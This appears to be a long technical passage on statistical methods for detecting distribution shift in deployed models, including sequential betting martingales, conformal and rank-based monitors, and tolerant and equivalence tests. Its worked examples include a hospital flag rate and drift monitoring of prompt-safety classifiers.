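A monitor with no planned end needs an infinite list of significance levels that add up to alpha. Podkopaev and Ramdas tried two lists, one that gives test i a level of α/2ⁱ and another that gives it 6α/(π²i²). If alpha is 0.05, the thirtieth test has a level of about 0.00003 under the second list and less than one in ten billion under the first.

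With the first list, the lower bound stops tightening as data accumulate, because the standard error shrinks as 1/√i while the critical value grows as √i. In the simulation, with 25 new values before each test, the bound levels off at about 0.12 below the true rate. With the second list, the margin after 1,000 values is about 0.06, compared with 0.02 for a bound computed only once. The betting bound was tighter than either correction at every sample size examined.

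The Bonferroni correction is too conservative here because it sets aside a separate part of alpha for each test, even though the tests overlap. A test on 1,000 values shares 975 of them with the test before it, so their false alarms mostly coincide.

### A bound on ever being wrong, or on how soon

Statisticians offer two different guarantees for a monitor that runs indefinitely. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas (2026), in *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales*, set them side by side:

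- The *probability of false alarm* is the chance that the monitor ever raises an alarm if nothing shifts. The analyst requires it to be at most alpha.
- The *average run length* is the average time until an alarm if nothing shifts. The analyst requires it to be at least some number γ, such as 10,000 cases.

If there is any chance that a monitor never raises a false alarm, its average run length (the average time to a false alarm when no shift occurs) is infinite. A monitor with a finite average run length is therefore certain to raise a false alarm eventually if no shift occurs.

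The average run length comes from an older line of work that began with E. S. Page's *CUSUM* (cumulative sum) procedure of 1954. CUSUM keeps a running total of evidence for a shift. Each new case adds the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the shifted distribution to its probability under the source. Suppose the hospital knows that the source flag rate is 10% and wants to detect a rise to 16%. A flagged case then adds ln(0.16/0.10) = 0.470, and an unflagged case adds ln(0.84/0.90) = −0.069. Whenever the total falls below zero, the monitor resets it to zero. With no shift, the total drifts down by about 0.015 per case on average and keeps returning to zero. At a flag rate of 16%, it drifts up by about 0.017 per case.

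An alarm threshold of ln(10,000), or 9.2, guarantees an average run length of at least 10,000 cases. With this threshold, the monitor detects the rise after roughly 500 cases. Because of the resets, the delay does not depend on how long the monitor ran before the shift.

A monitor can have a long average run length and still often raise false alarms early. If it raises a false alarm on the first day in half of all deployments, and after 20,000 days in the rest, its average run length is about 10,000 days. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas therefore also guarantee that their procedures raise a false alarm within the first m cases with probability at most m/γ. Average run length suits a team that investigates each alarm and restarts the monitor, but a hospital that would withdraw the model after one alarm is better served by a bound on the probability of ever raising a false alarm.

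### Testing by betting

An analyst can bound the chance of ever raising a false alarm by using a test martingale, the running score of evidence described earlier for concept-shift tests. The score is easiest to understand as a gambler's wealth.

The gambler starts with one unit of money and bets against the null hypothesis before each observation. The bets must be fair, meaning that they do not increase the gambler's expected wealth if the null is true. In the hospital, a suitable bet multiplies the wealth by 1.6 if the next case is flagged and by 0.933 if it is not. If the true flag rate is 10%, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 1.6 + 0.9 × 0.933 = 1, so the bet is fair. If the rate has risen to 16%, the logarithm of the wealth grows by 0.017 per case on average, and the wealth reaches 20 after about 174 cases.

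The monitor raises an alarm when the wealth reaches 1/α, which is 20 when α is 0.05. If the null is true, the probability that this ever happens is at most α, a result known as *Ville's inequality* (1939). To see why, let p be the probability that the wealth ever reaches 20, and suppose the gambler stops playing at that moment. The expected final wealth is then at least 20p. Fair bets cannot raise the expected wealth above the starting unit, so 20p is at most 1 and p is at most 0.05.

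The inequality holds at all times simultaneously, so the analyst can check the wealth after each case and stop at any point, or continue for years, without correcting for the number of checks.

### Conformal test martingales

The hospital's gambler knew that the source flag rate was exactly 10%. Usually nobody knows the source distribution. Vladimir Vovk and co-authors solved this problem in 2003 with *conformal test martingales*, which bet on ranks instead of raw values. The method has four steps:

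1. Score each new observation with a fixed rule, such as the size of the model's prediction error. Here, a high score means that the observation is unusual.
2. Rank the score among all the scores so far, including its own, to get a conformal p-value, which is low for an unusually high score. Break ties at random.
3. Multiply the wealth by a function of the p-value whose average over the interval from 0 to 1 is exactly one. A common choice is the *power martingale*, which multiplies by ε × p^(ε−1) for some ε between 0 and 1.
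4. Raise an alarm when the wealth reaches 1/α.

With ε = 0.5, a p-value of 0.01 multiplies the wealth by 5, a p-value of 0.25 leaves it unchanged, and a p-value of 1 halves it. Three cases in a row with p-values of 0.02, 0.03 and 0.05 multiply the wealth by 3.54 × 2.89 × 2.24, or about 23, which is enough for an alarm. One low p-value may come from an odd case, but Hennhöfer and colleagues point out that the wealth grows steadily only with a sustained run of them.

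The bets are fair because the p-values are independent and uniform when the stream is exchangeable. The newest score is then equally likely to have any rank among the scores so far, and its rank is independent of the order in which the earlier scores arrived. The method can therefore be used without knowing the source distribution. Vovk also built CUSUM-style versions, which compare the current wealth with its lowest earlier value and so guarantee an average run length.

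### When shifted data join the comparison pool

Conformal test martingales have a weakness called *contamination*. After a shift, the monitor adds each shifted observation to the pool it uses to rank the next one, so shifted observations soon look ordinary.

Suppose every score after the shift is higher than every score before it, which should be easy to detect. After 100 source cases, the first shifted case gets a p-value below 1/101. The hundredth is ranked with 99 other shifted cases, so its p-value can lie anywhere between 0 and 0.5. For the nine-hundredth, the range is 0 to 0.9, close to the 0 to 1 range of an unshifted stream. With ε = 0.5, the wealth grows on average only while the upper end of this range is below 0.68.

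The next table follows the gambler's typical wealth, calculated from the average of its logarithm.

| Source cases before the shift | Shifted cases until the typical wealth reaches 20 |
|---|---|
| 5 | Never (it peaks at about 3) |
| 100 | 21 |
| 1,000 | 156 |

Contamination causes the result in the first row. Ten shifted cases outnumber the five source cases, and the evidence then declines even though the shift is total. The result in the last row occurs because a gambler who keeps betting before the shift typically loses money, and must win it back afterward before the monitor can raise an alarm.

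Podkopaev and Ramdas found that conformal martingales can miss shifts that begin early or develop gradually. They changed the share of one class from 25% to 75%, which lowered a classifier's accuracy by more than ten percentage points, and ran a martingale 50 times in each setting. When the stream was shifted from its first case, the wealth never grew, which is correct under the null being tested because a stream that is shifted throughout is exchangeable. When 100 source cases came before the shift, only a small fraction of the runs detected it. The martingales also had little power when the class share rose by five points every 75 cases, although they consistently detected rises of 20 points every 150 cases.

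### Keeping the reference sample fixed

Ranking every new case against the same source sample avoids contamination, but the p-values are then no longer independent because they all depend on the chance features of that sample. A gambler who notices a pattern in them can grow rich even though nothing has shifted. Two methods published in 2026 address this problem differently.

Shalev Shaer and colleagues tax the bets. Liu, Prinster and Orabona (2026), in *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times*, set out the method as follows. Let p be the share of reference scores at or below the new score, and let η be the bet, between −1 and 1. A positive η is a bet that scores have risen. Each case multiplies the wealth by

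1 + κ(η(p − 1/2) − |η|ε),

where κ is a scaling constant that keeps the result from going negative. The tax ε is the largest error that the reference sample is likely to make in estimating the share of the source distribution below any score. For n reference scores and a failure probability δ, one choice is √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)). With δ = 0.05, this is 0.043 for 1,000 reference scores and 0.30 for 20.

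The gambler therefore profits only if the average p differs from 1/2 by more than the tax. If the reference sample is within its error limit, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most α. Including the cases where it isn't, the overall chance is at most α + (1 − α)δ, or 9.75% when α and δ are both 0.05.

Kuang and Xia (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales*, avoid the tax by calculating exactly how the ranks depend on one another. The n reference scores divide the number line into n + 1 slots. If nothing has shifted, the probability that the new case number t lands in a given slot is

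(1 + earlier visits to that slot)/(n + t).

With n = 3, there are four slots, and the first new case lands in each with probability 1/4. If it lands in the top slot, the second case lands there with probability 2/5 and in each of the others with probability 1/5. If the second case also lands in the top slot, the third lands there with probability 3/6.

Counting gaps shows why. Before case t arrives, the n + t − 1 existing scores divide the line into n + t gaps. By exchangeability, the new score is equally likely to fall into any of them. A slot starts with one gap and gains another with each visit. Kuang and Xia derive the same formula from the distribution of the slots' widths.

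The gambler now chooses a probability for each slot, and the wealth is multiplied by the chosen probability divided by the true one. Suppose the gambler expects higher scores and gives the top slot 0.4. The first visit multiplies the wealth by 0.4/0.25 = 1.6. The second multiplies it by 0.4/0.4 = 1, so it adds no evidence. This makes sense because a second visit may only mean that the top slot is wide. In 6.4% of random reference samples of three, more than 60% of the source distribution lies above the highest score.

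Kuang and Xia bet with two scoring rules. The first gives more weight to one end of the ranks and responds to scores that rise or fall overall. The second gives more weight to both ends than to the middle and responds to a change in spread. When they widened a normal distribution's standard deviation from 1 to 1.5, with 1,000 reference scores, the second rule detected the change within 1,000 cases in nearly every run. The first rule, the taxed method and the ordinary conformal martingale almost never did. An analyst who does not know which kind of change to expect can split the starting money equally between the rules, which at worst halves the final wealth compared with betting it all on the better rule.

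They also tested the methods on CIFAR-10-C, a set of CIFAR-10 photographs with 15 kinds of artificial corruption, such as fog. The score was the entropy of a classifier's softmax output, which is high when the classifier spreads its probability over many classes. Each trial had a few clean reference images, followed by up to 5,000 images with one corruption at its highest severity. The table gives how many corrupted images each method needed to detect the shift in 80% of 150 trials.

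| Clean reference images | Rule for overall rises and falls | Both rules, half the money each | Ordinary conformal martingale | Taxed bets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 28 | 40 | 176 | Not within 5,000 |
| 30 | 23 | 28 | 61 | 3,757 |
| 50 | 20 | 26 | 40 | 94 |

The taxed method does badly with 20 images because its tax of 0.30 is large: the average rank of the corrupted images has to move from 0.5 to above 0.8 or below 0.2. Its disadvantage is smaller with a large reference sample. In nine simulations with 1,000 reference scores, Kuang and Xia's first rule needed 10% to 23% fewer cases than the taxed method to reach 80% detection.

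The two methods also bound false alarms differently. Kuang and Xia's bound is marginal, meaning it holds on average over reference samples, while the other method's bound holds individually for all but a fraction δ of reference samples. Kuang and Xia prove that a test whose bound held for every reference sample and source distribution would have power of at most alpha.

### Why a long quiet period delays detection

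In the CIFAR-10-C trials, the shift began with the first new image. In practice, a shift often comes after months of normal operation, when a gambler who has bet steadily has already lost most of the money. After 10,000 cases without a shift, the hospital's gambler, who multiplies the money by 1.6 or 0.933, typically needs about 8,900 more cases at the higher flag rate to reach a wealth of 20.

Liu and colleagues divide the starting money among an endless series of gamblers, one for each possible starting time. Each keeps a share in cash until that time and then starts betting, so the gambler who starts just after the shift has lost nothing. The shares must add up to one because Ville's inequality requires the total to start at one unit. The share for starting time s shrinks roughly as 1/(s × (ln s)²).

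The gambler who starts after 10,000 quiet cases has about a millionth of the money. That share has to grow by a factor of about 24 million to bring the total to 20. Because it grows exponentially, at a rate of 0.017 per case, this takes about 990 cases instead of 8,900.

Experiments on the taxed bets show the same contrast. Liu and colleagues simulated normally distributed scores whose mean shifted by one standard deviation, using 1,000 reference scores. The original method's median delay rose from 24 cases when the shift was immediate to 216 when it came after 4,000 cases. With restarts, the delay in these simulations grew by 2.2 to 3.8 cases each time the period before the shift became 2.7 times as long. When corrupted ImageNet photographs followed 8,000 clean ones, the median delay was 51 images with restarts and 245 without.

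Liu and colleagues prove that if a monitor's chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most α, its delay in detecting a shift must grow at least logarithmically with the length of the quiet period before it.

1. Take the stretch from case t to case 2t and cut it into m windows of d cases each. The monitor's first alarm can fall in only one window, so the false-alarm probabilities of the windows add up to at most α. At least one window therefore has a false-alarm probability of at most α/m.
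2. Suppose the shift begins at the start of that window. The data up to the end of the window then differ from unshifted data only in the last d cases. The KL divergence between the two situations is d × KL, where KL is the divergence of the shifted distribution from the source for a single case.
3. The monitor has to raise an alarm in this window with some useful probability r if the shift is there, but with probability at most α/m if it is not. Two situations that assign such different probabilities to one event must be far apart in KL divergence. The exact condition is d × KL ≥ r × ln(m/α) − ln 2.

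Since m is about t/d, the required d grows with ln t. The argument applies even to a monitor that knows the source and shifted distributions exactly. In the hospital, KL is 0.017 per case, which is also the growth rate of the gambler's log wealth. For a monitor to detect the rise within d cases at least half the time, whenever it starts, d must be at least about 165 when t is 10,000 and about 283 when t is a million.

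A CUSUM monitor avoids this because it can keep raising false alarms at a constant rate, so its delay depends on ln γ. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas showed that ordinary conformal martingales can need a delay proportional to the quiet period, and Vovk's CUSUM-style versions a delay proportional to √γ. The new versions they propose restart at every case, learn how to score the data, and reach the logarithmic rates. The same statistic can give either guarantee, depending on how the restarted martingales are weighted. It bounds the probability of ever raising a false alarm if the weights sum to one, and the average run length if every weight is one.

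### The limit set by the reference sample

Kuang and Xia prove that a monitor is not guaranteed to detect a shift, even with an endless stream of shifted data, when the reference sample is fixed and the monitor must control false alarms for every possible source distribution.

If the n reference scores come from P and the stream comes from Q, the monitor should raise an alarm. If both come from Q, any alarm is false. These situations differ only in the n reference scores, because the stream comes from Q in both. A longer stream gives more information about Q but none about P.

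A monitor that tells the two situations apart is therefore a test of whether those n scores came from P or Q. Its power cannot exceed that of the best such test, even one that knows both distributions. For normal distributions whose averages differ by μ standard deviations, the best test at the 0.05 level has power

Φ(√n × μ − 1.645).

With 20 reference scores and a shift of half a standard deviation, √20 × 0.5 is 2.236 and the limit is Φ(0.591), or about 72%. In more than a quarter of deployments, the monitor would never detect the shift.

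| Reference scores | Highest possible power, shift of 0.5 standard deviations | Highest possible power, shift of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 47% | 16% |
| 20 | 72% | 23% |
| 50 | 97% | 41% |
| 200 | over 99.9% | 88% |

The same limit explains the earlier result that, with 1,000 reference cases, no window was long enough to detect a rise in the flag rate from 26% to 29% with 80% power. By the argument above, no test can achieve more than about 68% power in this case. Source cases that arrive before the shift can raise the limit because they provide more data about P. An analyst who expects small shifts gains more from a larger reference sample than from monitoring for longer.

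### A monitor with simulated thresholds

Many monitors in use have no proven false-alarm rate. In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) studied a monitor on four models that screen prompts to a language model for harmful content. After every prompt, the monitor computes the KS statistic between the latest 100 or 200 scores and a frozen reference sample.

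Consecutive windows overlap almost completely, so the usual critical value does not apply. Leong instead ran the monitor on 50 streams of harmless prompts, recorded the highest KS statistic in each, and set the alarm threshold at the 97th percentile of these maxima. This treats a whole stream as one test, which accounts for both the repetition and the overlap. The target is a false alarm in about 3% of streams of the same length and kind.

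On 500-prompt streams without a shift, Leong measured false-alarm rates of 2.0%, 3.0%, 8.0% and 9.5% for the four classifiers, but did not establish the cause of the spread. One possible cause is the small number of calibration streams, since the 97th percentile of 50 values lies between the second and third largest. If the streams were independent, a threshold at the second largest value could have a real false-alarm rate from about 0.7% to 9%, and one at the third largest from about 1.7% to 12%. The calibration streams also shared prompts with the streams used to measure false alarms, so the measured rates are not an independent check.

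The monitor eventually raised an alarm on all 800 shifted streams. In 106 of them, either the alarm came before the shift or the monitor also raised one on the matching unshifted stream, so 86.8% counted as valid detections. The shifts were large, since most replaced harmless prompts with harmful ones.

The calibration covers only the stream length that Leong tested. If each stretch of 500 prompts had an independent 3% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm over 10,000 prompts would be 46%. At 9.5% per stretch, it would be 86%.

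Leong also tried a betting monitor that starts a new martingale at each prompt and keeps the latest 50. For each classifier, it raised false alarms in at most 1% of 200 unshifted streams, although those streams reused the 500 reference scores. Leong does not claim a bound on the probability of ever raising a false alarm, because every new martingale starts with a fresh unit of money and the monitor's p-values all depend on one frozen reference sample. Giving successive martingales shrinking shares of a single unit would remove the first obstacle, and Kuang and Xia's rank formula would remove the second.

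The lower false-alarm rate also reduced power. When harmful prompts gradually rose to 20% of traffic, the betting monitor detected the change in 13% of streams for one classifier, Llama Guard, while the KS monitor detected it in 97%.

Real traffic poses a further problem for simulated thresholds because harmless prompts come from many sources, such as programming questions and casual conversation, and each source can have its own typical scores. On such a mixture, the KS monitor's false-alarm rate was 5.4 times as high until Leong recalibrated it on representative traffic.

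## What may one believe after an alarm, or after silence?

An alarm is evidence that the null hypothesis is false. For an ordinary two-sample test, this means that source and target differ in some way that affects the test statistic. The difference may be tiny, and its cause may not be the one the analyst had in mind. For example, Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *USAD*, test batches of queries to an image classifier against a stock of clean images to detect adversarial attacks. They point out that a harmless shift in the same image features can also set off the alarm, because the null hypothesis is that the distributions are equal, not that there is no attack.

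### Significance and size

Two real datasets almost never come from exactly the same distribution, so with enough data a test rejects nearly every time. At the 0.05 level, the KS test rejects when the largest gap between the two cumulative curves exceeds 0.061 with 1,000 samples a side, but with a million a side the threshold is only 0.0019.

A p-value depends on both the size of the difference and the size of the sample, so it does not show on its own how large the difference is. In the hospital example, a rise in the flag rate from 10% to 16% gave a p-value of 0.013 with 1,000 reference cases and 200 new ones. With a million cases on each side, a rise from 10% to 10.1% gives a p-value of 0.019. The p-values are similar, but the first rise could mean a large increase in urgent reviews, while the second means one extra flag per thousand patients. A confidence interval shows how large the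 rise might be. It runs from 0.6 to 11.4 percentage points for the 200 new cases, and from 0.02 to 0.18 points for the million.

The training sixes in the official MNIST split are slightly tilted, a real example of a statistically significant but unimportant difference. Rabanser and colleagues noticed these sixes among the images that a domain classifier had most confidently assigned to one side of the split. The p-value for the sixes was 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰, far below the Bonferroni threshold of 6.3 × 10⁻⁵.

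That threshold corrects for the 784 pixels but not for the choice of the digit, which the researchers made after looking at the data. Correcting for both would hardly change the result, because multiplying the p-value by 7,840, for ten digits and 784 pixels, still leaves about 0.000002. The difference is real but barely visible to a person, and a separate check on the classifier's errors indicated that it was harmless.

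### Alarms on a production table

Pullu and colleagues' study of the 137.5-million-row Trendyol table shows how uninformative alarms can become outside a benchmark. The alarm rates below are averages over the study's eight scenarios, each with 50 successive windows. Four scenarios had strong changes to the artificial labels, and four had weak ones.

| Test | Alarms in windows with changed labels | Alarms in windows without |
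|---|---|---|
| KS test on each column | 100% | 100% |
| KS tests on random projections | 100% | 100% |
| MMD with a Gaussian kernel | 100% | 98.4% |
| MMD with random Fourier features, threshold set on quiet windows | 40.2% | 3.2% |

The three tests with standard thresholds raised an alarm almost everywhere, so their alarms carried no information about the labels. According to the paper, the size of the table does not explain the KS test's alarms, because that test used only 10,000 reference rows and 20,000 rows from each window. Two identifier columns, for content and its owners, had a KS gap of about 0.20 whether or not the labels had changed. A gap that large passes the threshold with only about 150 rows on each side.

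The gap in the identifier columns could have come from their many distinct values (about 5.9 million in one column and 183,000 in the other), from uneven sampling, or both. The researchers took rows from the top of the reference table on one side and from the top of each window on the other. They did not run the experiment that would separate these causes, but as a safeguard they recommend sampling both sides in the same way or removing the identifiers. Raising the threshold enough to ignore the identifier gap would also have hidden the real change in the labels, which produced a gap of only about 0.06.

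Pullu and colleagues suspect, but have not confirmed, that the Gaussian-kernel test's bandwidth varied because they re-estimated it from a small subsample for each window. A programming error is unlikely, since the same code had reproduced published results on images.

The threshold for the remaining test came from the 29 quiet windows of one scenario, in which the researchers had changed nothing. The test's 3.2% false-alarm rate amounts to one window in each scenario, number 25. The collections in that window were 19% larger than average and had lower similarity scores, perhaps because someone had loaded many of them together. Pullu and colleagues regard the alarm there as correct, since the data did differ. Their rate counts alarms in windows without an artificial change, but natural variation can make the null hypothesis false in those windows too, so it is not a Type I error rate.

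The researchers also caution that 29 values are too few to establish a 1% error rate, that window 25 largely determined the threshold, and that the reported rate includes some of the windows they used to set the threshold.

The natural variation in window 25 was also larger than the weak changes, none of which the calibrated test detected. The weak change raised the share of positive labels by only about 0.6 percentage points in a fully affected window, while the share in window 25 was naturally 2.8 points lower than usual.

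### A null hypothesis that allows a small difference

Setting the threshold on quiet windows is an informal way to allow for harmless differences. A *tolerant test* builds the allowance into the null hypothesis, which becomes

distance between P and Q ≤ ε,

where the analyst chooses the tolerance ε in advance. *Testing Imprecise Hypotheses* (2025) gives a further reason for such a null: the reference distribution is often known only approximately, for example because it comes from an imperfect simulation. An exact test would then reject because of the error in the reference.

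In the hospital, the null could be that the flag rate has risen by at most two percentage points. The observed rise of 6 points, with a standard error of 2.76, is (6 − 2)/2.76 ≈ 1.45 standard errors above that tolerance. The one-sided p-value is 0.074, so the test does not reject. With a tolerance of one point, the p-value is 0.035 and the test rejects. The week's data therefore support the claim that the rate has risen by more than one point, but not quite that it has risen by more than two.

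An ordinary permutation test cannot test this null. *Are Two Datasets Close Enough With Statistical Significance?* (Zhou, Peng and colleagues, 2025) explains that a null permitting a small difference can be true even when source and target cases are not exchangeable. Shuffling the source and target labels tests for exact equality, so with a million cases the test would raise an alarm over a one-point rise that the analyst had decided to tolerate.

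Their test instead uses a version of MMD that adjusts for how concentrated the two distributions are, since pairs with the same MMD can be easier or harder to tell apart. It raises an alarm when the estimate exceeds

ε + 1.645 × (standard error),

which keeps the false-alarm rate near 5% in large samples even if the true distance is exactly ε.

Choosing ε is difficult because a kernel distance such as 0.05 has no obvious practical meaning. Zhou and colleagues suggest measuring the distance between two datasets whose difference is known to be acceptable. For example, models trained on ImageNet also work well on the photo dataset Pascal VOC, so the distance between the two can serve as the tolerance. Without such a pair, the analyst can add increasing amounts of noise to the source data and use the distance produced by the largest amount that still seems negligible. Two shifts at the same distance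 can affect a model very differently, which is a reason to set the tolerance on the model's errors instead.

### What tolerance costs

For a single rate, allowing a tolerance requires a fairly modest increase in sample size. If the flag rate truly rises by six points and the analyst tolerates two, the test must detect the remaining four, so it needs about (6/4)² = 2.25 times as many cases as with no tolerance. Zhou and colleagues prove a bound of the same form for their kernel test, in which the sample size grows as one over the square of the distance beyond the tolerance.

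For a whole distribution over k categories, the cost can be much higher. Canonne, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *The Price of Tolerance in Distribution Testing*, consider tests that must distinguish pairs of distributions at most ε₁ apart from pairs at least ε₂ apart, in ℓ₁ distance. Up to a constant factor, any such test needs at least

max(k^(1/2)/ε₂², k^(2/3)/ε₂^(4/3)) + (k/ln k) × max(ρ, ρ²), where ρ = ε₁/ε₂².

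The first part is the earlier formula for testing exact equality. The second part gives the extra samples needed for tolerance. It is zero when ε₁ is zero and otherwise grows almost in proportion to k. Canonne and colleagues also give a test that works with the sample size from the same formula, with k in place of k/ln k.

Suppose the analyst wants to detect a distance of 0.1. Ignoring the constants, the formulas give the following numbers of samples.

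| Categories | No tolerance | Tolerance of 0.05, lower bound | Tolerance of 0.05, enough for the known test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,000 | 1,500 | 3,500 |
| 1,000 | 3,200 | 6,800 | 28,000 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 37,000 | 260,000 |

Going from 100 categories to 10,000 multiplies the required sample size by 10, the square root of the hundredfold increase, when the null is exact equality, and by between 24 and 74 when the null allows a tolerance. The sample size grows faster with a tolerance because the analyst has to estimate how large the difference is rather than only detect one, and estimating it is nearly as hard as learning the frequency of every category.

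A very small tolerance raises the number in the table relatively little. With 10,000 categories, raising ε₁ from 0 to 0.01 at most doubles it. The increase depends on ε₁/ε₂² rather than ε₁/ε₂. Halving both distances, to 0.025 and 0.05, quadruples the second part of the formula even though their ratio stays the same.

This sample requirement is consistent with the smaller bound for the kernel test. The kernel test needs fewer samples because a fixed kernel gives little weight to many of the differences between two distributions, whereas the ℓ₁ distance counts them all.

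Even for a single rate, no test can reliably distinguish a shift just below the tolerance from one just above it. *When Is a Relevance Threshold Statistically Resolvable?* (2026) shows that if two possible effects are 2d standard errors apart and the estimate is normally distributed, the two error probabilities of any test between them add up to at least 2 × (1 − Φ(d)).

Suppose the hospital's tolerance is two points and the analyst wants to tell a one-point rise from a three-point rise. With 1,000 reference cases and 200 new ones, the standard error is about 2.5 points, so d is 0.4 and the two error probabilities add up to at least 69%, compared with 100% for a coin toss. To reduce each of them to 5%, the hospital would need about 5,300 reference cases and 5,300 new ones.

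### Silence is not evidence of safety by itself

When a test raises no alarm, either the distributions are close or the test had too little power to detect the difference. Suppose that in a quieter week the classifier flags 22 of 200 new cases, or 11%, compared with 10% of the 1,000 reference cases. The p-value is 0.67, but the data are still compatible at the 5% level with a rise of almost five points, which would increase the number of urgent reviews by about half.

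An ordinary test also rewards an analyst for collecting little data, since a smaller sample makes an alarm less likely. An *equivalence test* removes this incentive by reversing the hypotheses. Liu and Gandy (2026), in *Kernel Tests of Equivalence*, write the null as

distance between P and Q ≥ θ,

where θ is the *equivalence margin*, the smallest difference that would matter. Rejecting this null supports the claim that the shift is smaller than θ. The claim of safety now carries the burden of proof, and alpha bounds the probability of declaring safe a shift that reaches the margin. The method comes from drug trials, in which a manufacturer has to show that a cheaper drug works about as well as an existing one.

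The simplest version uses two one-sided tests. With a margin of three points, the hospital has to reject both the claim that the flag rate has risen by three points or more and the claim that it has fallen by three points or more. It can reject both if the larger of the two p-values is below the significance level. The table compares this with the ordinary test for a new rate of 11% and a reference rate of 10%.

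| Reference cases, new cases | Ordinary test: p-value for "no change" | Equivalence test: p-value for "a change of 3 points or more" |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 and 200 | 0.67 | 0.20 |
| 10,000 and 2,000 | 0.18 | 0.004 |
| 100,000 and 100,000 | below 0.0001 | below 0.0001 |

In the first row, neither test rejects and the hospital has learned little. In the second, it can conclude that the change is smaller than three points. In the last row, both tests reject, so it can conclude both that the flag rate has changed and that the change is too small to matter.

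Showing that the flag rate has changed by less than three points takes a lot of data. With 1,000 reference cases and 200 new ones, the equivalence test cannot reject even if the two observed rates are identical, because 1.645 standard errors come to 3.8 points, more than the three-point margin. If the true rate is unchanged, the hospital needs about 1,700 reference cases and 1,700 new ones for an 80% chance of confirming that any change is within the margin.

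Liu and Gandy extend the idea from a single rate to whole distributions by measuring the distance with MMD. One of their tests assumes that the estimate of MMD² is roughly normal. This holds in large samples if the distributions differ, but the approximation gets worse as the margin θ approaches zero, and the test then declares equivalence too often. Their other test uses the triangle inequality, by which the true distance is at most the measured distance plus the sampling error from each sample. It bounds these sampling errors by resampling the data and declares equivalence only if the measured distance plus the bound is below θ. This test controls Type I error better at small margins but has less power.

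They also propose choosing θ from the data, as the smallest difference for which the test would reach a given power. This makes the test usable when nobody can name a margin, but it weakens the conclusion, because a small sample then leads to a wide margin and "equivalent" means only "closer than this sample could be expected to show". A hospital deciding whether to keep using a model needs a margin based on the consequences of a shift.

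### How many alarms are true?

*Learning the climate of dynamical systems with state-space systems* (2025), which sets out both the ordinary and the reversed null for MMD, states that after a rejection "with probability 1−α the distributions are different". This is a common misreading of α, which is the probability of an alarm when nothing has shifted. The probability of a shift given an alarm also depends on the test's power and on how common shifts are.

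Suppose 1 window in 100 has a shift of a size that matters, alpha is 5% and the power against such a shift is 50%. Of 10,000 windows, 100 have shifted, and 50 of these cause an alarm. Of the other 9,900, 5%, or 495, cause a false alarm. So 50 of the 545 alarms, or about 9%, are true.

The same calculation is shorter in odds. An alarm multiplies the odds of a shift by power/alpha, here 0.50/0.05 = 10, which raises them from 1:99 to 10:99. Silence multiplies them by (1 − power)/(1 − alpha), here 0.53, which roughly halves the probability of a shift, from 1% to about 0.5%. That probability is low mainly because shifts are rare in this example.

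A stricter alpha makes an alarm stronger evidence of a shift and silence weaker evidence that there was none. The table below uses the power of the hospital's test to detect a rise from 10% to 16%, and again assumes that 1 window in 100 is shifted.

| Alpha | Power | Share of alarms that are true | Share of silent windows that have shifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 67.5% | 12% | 0.3% |
| 0.01 | 46% | 32% | 0.5% |
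| 0.001 | 24% | 71% | 0.8% |

Testing again is often better than lowering alpha. If any shift persists, an alarm on a second window multiplies the odds in the first example by another 10, raising the probability of a shift from 9% to about 50%. This assumes that false alarms in the two tests are independent. An unrepresentative reference sample would affect both tests, so the second should also use fresh reference data if possible.

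In the KS tests on the Trendyol table, the true and false alarm rates were both 100%. Their ratio is 1, so an alarm does not change the odds of a shift.

### Four readings of a test result

Statisticians have disagreed for a century about what a test result means, and the main positions lead to different conclusions about the hospital's alarm.

Ronald Fisher read the p-value as a graded measure of evidence against the null. A p-value of 0.013 means that either something fairly unusual has happened by chance or the flag rate has changed, and 0.0001 would be stronger evidence. After a non-significant result, Fisher would suspend judgement. His approach suits an analyst who wants to know how seriously to take one batch of data. Jerzy Neyman gave the best reply, which is that nothing guides the choice of test statistic without a stated alternative. The permutation test on the last digits of the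 case numbers is valid but useless, and the analyst can see that it is useless only by considering possible shifts.

Neyman and Egon Pearson treated a test as a rule for action. The analyst fixes alpha, the alternative and the sample size in advance, then acts as if the null were false after an alarm and true after silence. The analyst does not have to believe either, since the guarantee concerns how often the rule errs over many uses. Fisher replied that such a rule suits a factory inspecting batches of goods but not a scientist weighing evidence, because it treats a p-value of 0.049 the same as one of 10⁻¹⁰. His objection is much weaker for a deployed monitor, which, like the factory, applies one rule to a long series of batches, and someone has to decide each time whether to investigate. The rule still does not estimate how many of the alarms are true.

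Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of statistics, holds that data support a claim only if they come from a *severe test*, one that would probably have given a less favourable result if the claim were false. After seeing the data, the analyst calculates severity for claims about the size of a shift. The table gives approximate severities for the hospital's alarm, with 16% flagged, and for the quieter week, with 11% flagged.

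| Size | Severity of "the rise is larger than this" after the alarm | Severity of "the rise is smaller than this" after the quieter week |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 0.96 | 0.50 |
| 2 points | 0.93 | 0.66 |
| 3 points | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| 5 points | 0.64 | 0.95 |

The alarm is good evidence that the rise exceeds one point but poor evidence that it exceeds five. The quiet week is good evidence that any rise is below five points but hardly any evidence that it is below one. The severity of each claim is one minus the p-value of the corresponding test (tolerant for the alarm, one-sided equivalence for the quiet week), so the same rule applies to both. Severity also addresses the large-sample problem, because a tiny gap can be significant without being good evidence that the shift is large.

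The strongest objection to severity is that it ignores base rates. If shifts are rare enough, the claim that one occurred can pass with a severity of 0.96 and still probably be false. Mayo answers that the frequency of true claims in some population is not evidence about the particular claim under test. This is more convincing for a scientific theory than for a weekly monitor, because the monitor's windows form a population in which shifts have a frequency.

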